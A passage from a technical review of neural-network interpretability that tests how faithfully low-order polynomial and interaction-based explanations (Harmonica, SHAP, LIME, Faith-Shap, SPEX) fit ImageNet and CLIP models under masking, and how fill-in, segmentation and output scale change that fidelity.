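The networks discouraged from using large contexts fitted the training images less closely, but their loss rose less between training images and new ones. On two tabular datasets, Deng and colleagues found that such networks also resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to cause errors, better than normal networks did. In one case, accuracy under attack was 42% for a network discouraged from using large contexts, 38% for a normal one and 7% for one discouraged from using small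 contexts. These are reasons to want simpler interactions even if they don't make a network easier to explain. Whether they do is still a guess, because neither paper's main experiments include a fitted polynomial.

Deng and colleagues also used the modified networks to revisit the question behind BagNet. They compared accuracy on images with patches hidden at random, which breaks up an object's shape, and on images with only the border hidden, which preserves it. Networks discouraged from using large contexts did about as well with random hiding as with the border hidden, or better. Those discouraged from using small contexts did much better with only the border hidden, and normal networks fell in between. In 2021 Deng and colleagues took this to mean that normal networks mostly detect local patterns, much as Brendel and Bethge had argued. The 2025 paper describes normal networks' dependence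 on overall shape as moderate.

### Few interactions, but of what order?

The strongest claim that networks are simple comes from the same research group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a well-trained network has only a few large Möbius coefficients on any given input, and that these few reproduce its output on every mask. It counts a coefficient as salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest one. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) found about 20 to 80 salient coefficients per input by this standard. The image tasks in both papers were recognising the handwritten digit 3 and detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces, which are much easier than sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes.

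A count of 20 to 80 interactions is small only if many more are possible. Li and Zhang also studied three-dimensional shapes divided into 8 to 10 parts, which have between 256 and 1,024 possible interactions. For these shapes, 20 to 80 interactions could be anywhere from about 2% to 31% of the total.

The interactions below the threshold can also add up, because all of them contribute to the score of the unmasked image. A thousand coefficients, each 1% as strong as the largest, would add up to ten times the largest if they all had the same sign, and typically to about a third of the largest if their signs were random. Counting salient interactions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the error.

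Ren and colleagues prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions:

1. No interaction involves more than M regions.
2. The average output rises as more of the image becomes visible.
3. The output does not fall too sharply when parts of the image are hidden.

The first condition assumes what someone choosing a low-order polynomial needs to find out. Ren and colleagues support it with measurements on three language models, where high-order interactions were usually close to zero. They also argue that a product of 100 regions would disappear if any one of them was hidden, and that such fragility is a sign of overfitting. This is plausible for a classifier that needs all 100 regions, but max pooling over ten regions also produces a product of all ten, and it is not fragile because any one region is enough. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that high-order interactions arise in special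 cases, but argue that many of them can then be summarised as one simple effect.

One way to summarise them is to add a second kind of term. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses AND interactions, which are the Möbius terms, together with OR interactions, which contribute their weight whenever at least one member of the group is visible. The method splits the network's output on each mask into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients.

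The resulting list can be short even when the equivalent polynomial has high order. An OR of ten regions is one entry on the list, but as a polynomial it has order 10 and 1,023 Möbius terms. A function of four regions that scores 1 if any is visible and 2 if all four are needs just one AND and one OR, while its order-3 polynomial has 14 terms. Evidence for a few AND and OR interactions therefore supports a family of explanations that allows both types, whatever their order. It supports polynomials of order 2 or 3 only if each interaction on the list involves two or three regions.

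The list isn't unique either, because there are twice as many possible interactions as masks. Chen and colleagues ran the method twice on the same sentences and the same BERT language model, from different starting values. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%. To address this, they analyse several networks together and favour the interactions that the networks share.

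### Regions that always stay visible

Computing every Möbius coefficient requires all 2ⁿ masks, so many of these experiments vary only a few chosen regions and leave the rest of the image visible. Chen and colleagues compared ResNet-20 and VGG-16 this way on the digit 3, using a few important patches labelled by hand. They state that such an explanation covers only interactions between the chosen regions.

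This restriction makes the order look lower than it is. When a region always stays visible, its switch is always 1 and drops out of every product. The coefficient measured for a group T of varied regions is then the sum of F(T ∪ U) over all groups U of regions that were never hidden. For example, an experiment might vary three of an image's ten regions. If the score requires all ten to be visible, the result is a single product of order 3. If any one visible region is enough for the maximum score, the seven that are never hidden keep it there, and the three varied regions appear to have no effect. An experiment that varies eight patches cannot detect an order above 8.

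Within these limits, the tests by Chen and colleagues, including the one on images, provide some evidence that two networks trained for the same task are more likely to share low-order interactions than high-order ones. Noise may explain part of the difference, because high-order Möbius coefficients are more sensitive to it. Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which every part of the input could be hidden. For sentences of 15 word pieces, they evaluated BERT on all 32,768 masks and found that the salient interactions matched its outputs well.

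## Measured fidelity of low-order polynomials on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues directly measured how closely short polynomials follow a network's output when any part of a photograph may be hidden, which counting the network's strong interactions does not show. They cut each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs into 16 superpixels and took the class to which ResNet-101 gave the highest probability. They then compared several explanations with the network over masks that hide any number of superpixels.

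| Explanation | Order | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Masks off by 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.326 | 0.258 | 72% |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.312 | 0.252 | 74% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0.227 | 0.180 | 64% |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 0.210 | 0.165 | 61% |
| Harmonica | 2 | 0.169 | 0.134 | 54% |
| Harmonica | 3 | 0.157 | 0.123 | 50% |

The errors of the best explanation, order-3 Harmonica, are spread over most of the masks. Errors that followed a bell curve with a root mean square of 0.157 would have a mean absolute error of 0.125, and 52% of masks would be off by 0.1 or more. Both figures are close to the measured ones, so treating a few masks, such as the full photograph, as special cases would not repair the polynomial.

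The paper's abstract gives a more favorable figure, an error up to 31.8 times lower than that of other methods. This figure is for Harmonica-anchor with nine separate polynomials, on masks that hide at most one superpixel. Zhang and colleagues say the comparison is with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. But their numbers give a ratio of 5.4 for that method (0.232 against 0.043). The 31.8 ratio is for Integrated Hessians, an extension to pairs of features, whose error on the same masks was 1.37. Over all masks, a single order-3 polynomial has half the error of SHAP and a quarter less error than Faith-Shap.

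### The missing variance

Whether 0.157 is a large error depends first on the units. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they fitted the polynomials to the class probability or to its logit, but probability fits the numbers better. A ResNet logit usually changes by several units when half the image is removed, so an explanation as crude as SHAP would have an error much larger than 0.3. If the output were a logit with a standard deviation of 3, order-3 Harmonica would have an R² of 0.997, which is hard to believe when SHAP and LIME do so much worse.

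If the output is taken as a probability, a constant prediction of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Over all masks, Integrated Gradients had a root mean squared error of 0.511 and Integrated Hessians had one of 3.21. Both did worse than the constant, so beating them is not evidence of fidelity.

The best constant for each photograph would be a better reference, since its squared error is the variance of the masked-output function f. Zhang and colleagues do not report this variance, which is needed to calculate R². The table shows R² for several possible standard deviations of f, assuming a photograph with the average errors above.

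| Explanation | Standard deviation 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −1.66 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| SHAP | −1.43 | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the most extreme case possible, a network that returns 0 on half of the masks and 1 on the other half. The fitted order-3 polynomials therefore cannot have an average R² above 0.90. The true figure is probably much lower and could be anywhere from mediocre to fairly good. The average also hides differences between photographs, so R² has to be computed for each photograph before averaging.

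The same gap makes it hard to compare networks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. They also explained a small convolutional network that classifies IMDb film reviews, using whole sentences instead of superpixels and a probability as the output. The table gives root mean squared errors over all masks.

| Explanation | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | Film reviews |
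|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.258 | 0.266 | 0.326 | 0.089 |
| SHAP | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.312 | 0.167 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.210 | 0.074 |
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.052 |
| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.157 | 0.048 |

VGG-16 has the smallest order-3 error of the three image networks and ResNet-101 the largest. This is consistent with Brendel and Bethge's tests, in which VGG-16 behaved most like a sum of local evidence. But ResNet-101 is also more accurate, and a more confident network's probability can fall further when evidence is removed. Every explanation, including the order-1 ones, has a larger error on ResNet-101. As a share of SHAP's squared error, order-3 Harmonica's squared error is 31% for ResNet-18, 27% for VGG-16 and 25% for ResNet-101, so ResNet-101 has the smallest relative error.

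The film-review network looks far easier to approximate, with an error less than a third of ResNet-101's. A plausible reason is that its filters span three to five words, so few of them cross from one sentence to the next, and sentences can interact only through those few, the pooling and the later layers. A long review may also keep the same verdict when half its sentences are removed, in which case f varies little and every error shrinks.

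Whether order-3 Harmonica looks more faithful on reviews or on ImageNet photographs depends on which explanation it is compared with. Its squared error is 8% of SHAP's on reviews and 25% on photographs, but 29% of LIME's on reviews and 23% on photographs.

### How much of the improvement comes from order

In both tables, the error falls as the order rises, but the explanations also differ in how they were fitted. The tables therefore don't show that pairs of regions matter a great deal or that triples matter only a little.

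Zhang and colleagues report Harmonica polynomials only of orders 2 and 3, so their results don't show how much pairwise terms add to an order-1 polynomial. The order-1 methods LIME and SHAP favour some masks over others, while Harmonica weights all masks equally, as the test does. SHAP is a poor substitute for an order-1 Harmonica polynomial because the Shapley polynomial can have a far lower R² than the best order-1 polynomial. On the ImageNet photographs, the best order-1 polynomial could be almost as good as order 2 or no better than a constant.

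At order 2, Faith-Shap and Harmonica use the same terms, but their different fitting methods lead to very different errors. On ResNet-101, Faith-Shap's mean squared error is 0.044 and Harmonica's is 0.029. This gap is nearly four times the improvement Harmonica gets from adding all 560 triples. Part of the gap must come from Faith-Shap's heavy weighting of nearly complete and nearly blank images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that part also comes from estimating Faith-Shap from a sample of masks, which they did because computing it in full required too much computation.

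Sampling error may also explain why adding third-order terms helps so little. Going from order 2 to order 3 reduces Harmonica's mean squared error by 14% on ResNet-101, 13% on ResNet-18, 11% on VGG-16 and 13% on the film reviews. With 16 superpixels, an order-3 polynomial has 697 coefficients to estimate, against 137 at order 2, so a shortage of masks adds more error at order 3. For ordinary least squares, sampling adds p/(T − p) of the approximation error, rather than the p/T given earlier, when the number of masks T is not much larger than the number of terms p.

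The paper reports using 2,000 masks for a test on short film-review sentences, but gives no number for any other test. If the ImageNet test also used 2,000 and Harmonica behaved like ordinary least squares, sampling would add 7% at order 2 and 53% at order 3.

| ResNet-101, mean squared error | Order 2 | Order 3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.0287 | 0.0245 | 14% |
| Implied approximation error, 2,000 masks | 0.0267 | 0.0160 | 40% |
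| Implied approximation error, 20,000 masks | 0.0285 | 0.0237 | 17% |

With 2,000 masks, the triples would matter much more than the published figures suggest. This calculation is only a guide, because the lasso penalty reduces the effect of sampling noise but adds its own error by shrinking every coefficient. With 10 superpixels, where order 3 has only 176 terms, adding the third order reduced the squared error by 31%. That is consistent with the calculation, although a photograph cut into fewer regions may also have less of its variance above order 3.

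The measured 0.157 combines the effects of omitted high-order terms, sampling noise and shrinkage. It is an upper limit for the best order-3 polynomial, which cannot do worse than the one Harmonica found. A correctly computed truthful gap would separate the effect of the omitted terms from the other two, but the published gaps do not follow the definition. Evaluating all 65,536 masks would have removed the sampling noise and allowed a fit without the penalty that causes shrinkage.

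### Patches and captions in CLIP

Butler and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because they fit an order-1 polynomial and one with interactions to the same uniform masks and score both by R². However, their image test uses a transformer, CLIP-ViT-B/32, rather than a convolutional network. The 60 to 85 features are 48 image patches and the words of a caption. The output is the contrastive loss, which is low when the image fits its own caption better than it fits the others.

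The experiment used roughly 700 to 4,400 masks for each of 50 image–caption pairs, depending on the number of features and the budget being tested, and measured R² on 1,000 new masks. As the number of masks grew, the order-1 lasso stopped improving, while ProxySPEX continued to improve and widened its lead. An order-1 polynomial here has at most 86 coefficients, so even 1,100 masks leave little sampling noise. The remaining error arises mostly because order-1 polynomials cannot approximate this model closely.

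It is less clear how far interactions close the gap. Butler and colleagues report that faithfulness improves by about 15% to 25% over order-1 methods, but this is an average over four tasks, only one of which involves images. However, the SPEX polynomials with an R² above 0.9 that they used to study hierarchy include some for image–caption pairs, so sparse polynomials can follow CLIP closely over uniform masks for at least some inputs. When they kept only the largest coefficients of these polynomials, R² rose steadily with the number kept.

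Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients are enough to match the full polynomial extracted from the trees, so 200 terms preserve whatever R² the trees achieved, high or low. This finding is about sparsity, not order. With 85 features, 200 terms is about 5% of the 3,656 possible up to order 2, but the 200 can include terms of higher order. Cross-validation chose between trees of depth 3, depth 5 and unlimited depth, and a deep tree can produce high-order terms. The advantage over the lasso therefore reflects all interactions combined, with no separate figure for order 2.

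They also used each polynomial to predict which features, for a given number removed, would change the output most, and then removed those features. With an order-1 polynomial, this only requires ranking the coefficients, but with interactions it requires solving a small integer program. ProxySPEX found more damaging removals than the lasso on the image–caption pairs, but SPEX did not, because it had too few masks. This test is closer than average R² to what people want from an explanation of a particular picture, but it rewards finding the right group of features even if the predicted size of the change is wrong.

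CLIP also has a source of interactions that an ordinary image classifier lacks. It computes one vector from the picture and another from the caption, and then takes the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose, ignoring the division by the vectors' lengths, that each vector were a plain sum of contributions, uᵢ from each visible patch i and vⱼ from each visible word j. The similarity would be

(Σ uᵢxᵢ) · (Σ vⱼyⱼ) = Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢyⱼ,

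where xᵢ and yⱼ are the switches for patches and words. This polynomial consists entirely of pairs, even though no two patches interact. Some of the failure of order-1 explanations on CLIP may therefore reflect the comparison of a picture with a text, and it would disappear if only the patches varied and the caption stayed fixed.

The same caution applies to *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), which fits order-2 polynomials to the similarity scores of CLIP and SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type. Its method, FIxLIP, minimises the mean squared error over masks that keep each patch or word independently with probability p. Choosing p above 0.5 concentrates the fit on pictures and captions that remain recognisable. Because the models encode pictures and captions separately, m masked pictures and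 m masked captions give m² similarity scores from only 2m encoder runs.

The number of terms is a problem even at order 2. A picture of 196 patches with a caption of 30 words has 25,425 pairs of features. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the 2,556 pairs among the 72 features with the largest individual effects, or only the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a word. The second option excludes all interactions between two patches, which are the only pairwise interactions an image classifier can have.

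They report that order-2 explanations outperform order-1 ones on ImageNet and on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The tests extend two standard measures to pairs of features. The first, the pointing game, checks whether the explanation highlights the right object. The second tracks the similarity score as features are added or removed in the order given by the explanation. Good results on either test show that pairs help to locate what matters, but neither test measures how much of the variance the polynomial reproduces.

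### Rankings as indirect evidence

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tests convolutional networks on ImageNet by removing image regions from most to least important. It ranks the regions with two Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an output among its inputs. The first-order index of a region counts only the variance due to that region alone, and the total index adds every interaction in which the region takes part. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class score as regions are removed, so a lower score means a better ranking. On ResNet50v2, the total index scored 0.121 and the first-order index 0.170. Differences on VGG16, EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 were similar.

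Interactions in these networks thus seem large enough to change which regions rank highest. The result does not show the order of these interactions, and a ranking can be right while the predicted scores are badly wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* also found that RISE ranked regions better than Occlusion, and treats this as a sign that higher-order information helps. This is weaker evidence, because both methods are order-1 explanations. Occlusion hides one region at a time, while RISE hides about half of the image at a time and scores a region by the average output over random masks that keep it visible. If a fair coin toss decides whether each region is hidden, that average is the constant plus the region's own Fourier coefficient. RISE ranks regions better because it averages over many backgrounds.

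Sobol indices could give much more direct evidence than a deletion score. For masks drawn by fair coin tosses, the first-order index of region i is f̂({i})² divided by the variance of f. Adding these indices over all regions gives exactly the R² of the best order-1 polynomial. The total index of region i is the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups that contain i, again divided by the variance. Adding the total indices counts a pair twice and a triple three times, so the sum A is the average order of the terms, weighted by their share of the variance. Since no term other than the constant has an order below 1,

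R² of the best order-d polynomial ≥ 1 − (A − 1)/d.

In the dog example, the first-order indices are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.04, which add up to the order-1 R² of 0.83 (after rounding). The total indices are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.17, so A is 1.22. The formula guarantees an R² of at least 0.78 at order 1 and 0.89 at order 2, and the actual values are 0.83 and 0.96. The total indices, one per region, are therefore enough to show that a low-order polynomial will work here. When A is large, the guarantee becomes useless, but low orders can still work, because a small share of variance at very high orders can raise A.

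### Exact R² at every order

Such bounds are unnecessary with 16 or fewer regions. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library whose benchmark stores model outputs for every mask in all cases with up to 16 features. One case is ResNet18 with 14 superpixels, which has 16,384 masks. *ShapleyOG* (2026) still uses this ResNet18 case, along with two vision transformers with 16 patches each, to test estimates of Shapley values, much as Fumagalli and colleagues did.

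Muschalik and colleagues describe order as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but the error they give for it uses Shapley weights. A complete table of outputs also gives the R² over uniform masks, in three steps:

1. For one region, pair up the masks that differ only in that region. Replace each pair of outputs by their average and half their difference (visible minus hidden).
2. Do the same for every other region in turn, working on the results of the previous round. The table now holds all the Fourier coefficients.
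3. Square the coefficients, leave out the constant, and add them up by order. The total up to order d, divided by the total for all orders, is the R² of the best order-d polynomial.

For 14 superpixels, the first two steps take about 230,000 additions and subtractions, which any computer can do quickly. The result avoids most of the problems with the ImageNet table because it includes order 1, fits every order in the same way, divides by the variance of each photograph, and has no sampling noise or shrinkage. Sorting the squared coefficients by size instead of by order gives the best R² for any number of Fourier terms, so the same table can also be used to assess sparsity.

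Most of the computation goes into running the network. Testing every mask of 1,000 photographs with 16 superpixels each takes 65.5 million runs, which may be why Zhang and colleagues fitted their polynomials to samples. Fifty photographs with 14 superpixels each take only about 820,000 runs, fewer than the million or so that Deng and colleagues could use for the interactions of a single image.

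## How masking, segmentation and output scale change the fidelity

A complete table of outputs gives an exact R² for only one masked-output function f. Besides the network and the photograph, f depends on how masked regions are filled in, how the image is segmented, and whether the output is a probability or a logit. Changing any of these choices produces a different f, which a short polynomial may fit much better or much worse. Measuring the error only on lightly masked images also changes R², even though f stays the same.

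### Blur, average colour and the size of the error

Zhang and colleagues also ran their ImageNet test filling the masked regions with either the average pixel value or a blurred copy of the image. The table gives root mean squared errors over all masks.

| Explanation | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.252 | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 0.236 | 0.048 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.230 | 0.035 |
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.130 | 0.023 |
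| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.116 | 0.022 |

Blurring regions instead of painting them over cuts the order-3 polynomial's error by a factor of five. LIME's error falls even more, by a factor of six, so both errors probably fall because blurring changes the output less, rather than because the network becomes easier to approximate. If a different fill-in shrank every change in the output to a fifth, every error would also shrink to a fifth, and R² would stay the same.

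The variance of f is unreported, so we can't tell whether R² rose or fell when blur replaced average colour. If f had a standard deviation of 0.3 with average colour, order-3 Harmonica's R² would be 0.85. With blur, R² would again be 0.85 if the standard deviation fell to 0.057, but only 0.46 if it fell to 0.03. Comparing Harmonica with the other methods doesn't resolve this, because its squared error rises from 21% of LIME's with average colour to 31% with blur, but falls from 24% to 21% of SHAP's.

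A gentle fill-in can also remove real interactions. The ReLU unit max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1) gives the product x₁x₂ when u is 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, and the best order-1 polynomial has an R² of 0.67. If u is still 0.5 for a blurred region, the sum inside the ReLU never drops below zero, so the output is (x₁ + x₂)/2 and an order-1 polynomial fits it exactly. This polynomial predicts that hiding one region halves the output, but removing the region completely would reduce the output to zero. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn more generally that a network may be insensitive to slight corruption of a region and still rely on it heavily.

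A harsh fill-in can instead create an interaction between regions. Suppose each visible region contributes 1 to the unit max(0, u₁ + u₂). The unit's output is additive if hidden regions contribute 0, but it becomes 2x₁x₂ if they contribute −1.

Comparing these errors with the main ImageNet results is also risky because Zhang and colleagues do not name the network they used for the fill-in test. With average colour, the errors of LIME and SHAP are close to their ResNet-18 errors in the main results and far from their ResNet-101 errors. Switching to average colour reduced the squared error of order-3 Harmonica by 23% if the network was ResNet-18, or by 45% if it was ResNet-101.

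### When the network responds to the mask

Networks usually train on whole photographs, so images with many blacked-out patches are unlike their training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. As they removed more patches, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the picture. Predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. They call this distortion missingness bias.

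A "beagle" score can fall because the black squares look like a crossword, even if they don't cover the beagle. This pattern depends on many squares at once, so the network's response to it may add high-order terms to f that have little to do with the photograph. A polynomial that reproduced these terms would be faithful to f, but it would partly describe the effect of the black squares.

Scattered holes are especially harmful, and uniform masks produce many of them. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50's accuracy fell faster when they removed random patches than when they removed the most important ones first, because the important patches tend to lie together and so leave fewer scattered holes.

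The bias is probably milder with the 16 large superpixels that Zhang and colleagues used. Jain and colleagues found it at every patch size they tried, but it was weaker for very large patches. Their largest, 56×56 pixels, also divide an image into 16 parts. Blur reduced the bias too without removing it, but the blur was light enough that a person could still roughly identify many fully blurred images.

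Jain and colleagues then produced LIME explanations with eight different fill-in colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little more than random ones would. Each colour defines its own f, so all eight explanations could still be faithful, each to a different function. But a user who sees only one explanation has no reason to think its ranking would stay the same with another colour.

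Some fill-ins also reveal what they are supposed to hide. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), a model trained to detect filled-in pixels found them much more easily when they all had one fixed value than when a noisy linear estimate replaced them. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that the outline of a hole can reveal the hidden object. Superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects, so blacking out a dog may leave a dog-shaped silhouette. A generative model that fills the hole with realistic content may redraw the dog's snout. If the evidence survives in any of these ways, hiding the region changes the score too little, and the region's coefficients will understate its importance.

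### Remedies that can raise the order

Jain and colleagues largely eliminated the bias by retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, but an explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

Balasubramanian and Feizi leave the weights unchanged and alter how the network processes a masked image. Their method, layer masking, keeps track of the hole through the network. At each layer it:

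1. sets the hidden positions to zero;
2. fills a narrow strip along the edge of the hole with averages of neighbouring visible values, so that the edge doesn't trigger the network's edge detectors;
3. applies the layer and updates the mask to match the layer's output.

The final pooling layer averages only the positions the mask still marks as visible. With this method, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet images correctly when up to half of their 16×16 patches were removed.

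That last average can create interactions. Suppose a network averages the evidence from two regions, worth 6 and 0. If a hidden region counts as zero evidence, the output is 3x₁, a polynomial of order 1. If the network averages over visible regions only, the output is 6 with just the first region visible and 3 with both, because showing the second region dilutes the evidence from the first. Then f = 6x₁ − 3x₁x₂, and the best order-1 polynomial has an R² of 0.91. Layer masking may therefore make predictions on masked images more sensible but harder to approximate with a low-order polynomial.

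Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct only the network's outputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and vector b so that predictions on masked images match the network's predictions on the originals as closely as possible. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and unmasked images. By this measure, MCal often matched or beat retraining, but their image tests used vision transformers on medical scans, not convolutional networks on photographs. The measure also misses errors that cancel, such as a tumour scan classified as healthy and a healthy scan classified as a tumour.

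A single correction for all masks cannot raise the order above the highest order among the original logits, because each corrected logit is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. But the bias depends on how much of the image is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate W and b for each masking rate. The correction then depends on the number of visible regions, and an arbitrary function of that number can have an order as high as the total number of regions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, each correction also has about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes.

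### Larger regions hide interactions

Merging two regions replaces their switches xᵢ and xⱼ with a single switch y. Since y² = y, the product xᵢxⱼ becomes y, and an interaction between the two regions becomes the effect of a single region. For the classifier that needs all four regions, the order-1 R² is 0.27 with four separate regions, 0.67 after merging them into two pairs, and 1 after merging all four into one. If the whole photograph is one region, an order-1 polynomial fits every network exactly, but it only gives the scores of the full and blank images.

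Merging regions can never raise the order of f, but it can lower R². For example, the best order-1 polynomial for f = 3x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃x₄ has an R² of 0.99. Merging regions 1 and 2 cancels their opposite effects and leaves only x₃x₄, for which the best order-1 polynomial has an R² of 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-101 with 10 superpixels as well as 16. The table gives root mean squared errors over all masks.

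| Explanation | 16 superpixels | 10 superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.312 | 0.306 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.169 | 0.142 |
| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.157 | 0.118 |

The squared error of order-3 Harmonica fell by 43%, while SHAP's fell by only 3%. Neighbouring patches usually interact more strongly than distant ones, so larger superpixels probably place many of the strongest interactions inside single regions. But order 3 is also much less restrictive with fewer regions, since it includes 17% of all possible terms with 10 regions and 1% with 16. For a function with random outputs, it would capture those same shares of the variance on average. Lower sampling error may also explain part of the improvement. If both tests used 2,000 masks, the earlier estimate implies that the approximation error fell by only about 20%.

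The errors are far smaller on MS-COCO photographs, where Zhang and colleagues apparently used the object outlines supplied with the dataset. Order-3 Harmonica had an error of 0.024, and SHAP 0.204. Harmonica's error hardly changed once masks could hide more than four segments, which suggests that most of the photographs had only a few. With three segments or fewer, every function has order at most 3, so an order-3 polynomial can match any network exactly. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the network combines objects in a simple way.

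The number of segments can also change the effect of the fill-in. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all of them, and that the difference grew with the number of segments. Small segments have nearly uniform colour, so their average is close to the original pixels. If every pixel were its own segment, this fill-in would not change the photograph. Using more segments can therefore reduce the error, even though it allows more interactions.

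### Staying close to the original photograph

Zhang and colleagues also measured the error on masks that hide at most a given number of superpixels, which they call the radius. The last row is for Harmonica-anchor, the variant with a separate polynomial around each anchor mask. All figures are for ResNet-101 with 16 superpixels.

| Most superpixels hidden | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
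| Number of masks | 17 | 137 | 2,517 | 39,203 | 65,536 |
| SHAP | 0.120 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.294 | 0.312 |
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.129 | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Harmonica-anchor, five polynomials of order 2 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.146 |

All the errors in the first column are avoidable. An order-1 polynomial can be exact on every mask that hides at most one region, as in the dog example. This takes only 17 runs here. In general, a polynomial of order r can be exact on every mask that hides at most r regions, because it has one coefficient for each of those masks.

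The paper's "31.8 times lower" error also applies only at this radius, so it doesn't measure how well a short polynomial can approximate the network in general. Harmonica-anchor with nine polynomials has an error only 2.8 times lower than SHAP's here. At radius 1, SHAP has a lower error than order-3 Harmonica on both ResNet-18 (0.103 against 0.125) and VGG-16 (0.104 against 0.129). SHAP matches the network exactly on the full photograph, while Harmonica is fitted across all masks.

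A smaller error near the photograph need not mean a higher R² either, because f also varies less there. If the 17 outputs had a standard deviation of 0.1, order-3 Harmonica's error of 0.105 would make R² negative. Gaudel and colleagues likewise found that R² does not always rise as LIME's neighbourhood shrinks. Their alternative for images, S-LIME, darkens each superpixel by a random amount instead of hiding it completely. As the maximum darkening approaches zero, the coefficients approach the gradient of the score. The fit no longer breaks down, but it describes how the score changes when regions dim slightly, which may be very different from how it changes when they disappear.

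Harmonica-local, another variant from Zhang and colleagues, still hides whole superpixels but samples only masks that hide few of them, which keeps the images close to the original photograph. Only about 77 of 2,000 uniformly sampled masks would hide four superpixels or fewer, so local sampling gives the regression far more data in that range. In their test at radius 4, Harmonica-local was more accurate than ordinary Harmonica within the radius and less accurate outside it.

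Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as a trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region an explanation applies to. They fitted linear explanations to a small two-feature neural network around one input. As the region shrank, the explanations agreed better with the network, and one coefficient changed sign. A user who doesn't know the region could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong. When two explanations are equally accurate and complex, they prefer the one with more coverage.

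Harmonica-anchor instead keeps full coverage but makes the explanation more complex by using several polynomials. Five order-2 polynomials have 685 coefficients in total, nearly the same as the 697 of one order-3 polynomial, and their squared error over all masks is 13% lower. The extra polynomials help most near the full photograph, where the nearest anchor's polynomial no longer also has to fit heavily masked images.

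But hiding one more superpixel can move an image from one anchor to another. The predicted change is then the difference between two polynomials, which may not match any coefficient in either. Zhang and colleagues measure this inconsistency as log k, where k is the number of polynomials, so five nearly identical polynomials get the same score as five that contradict each other. They also tried penalising differences between the polynomials. On short film-review sentences, a stronger penalty raised the error of five polynomials from 0.081 to 0.088, still below the 0.099 of a single order-2 polynomial.

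### Logits and probabilities

Suppose a two-class network has a logit of −6 + 4k for one class when k of three regions are visible. The order-1 polynomial −6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃, where xᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 otherwise, reproduces the logit exactly. The corresponding probability, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), is not linear in k, so no order-1 polynomial can match it exactly.

| Regions visible | Number of masks | Logit | Probability | Best order-1 polynomial for the probability |
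|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 | −0.159 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 1.159 |

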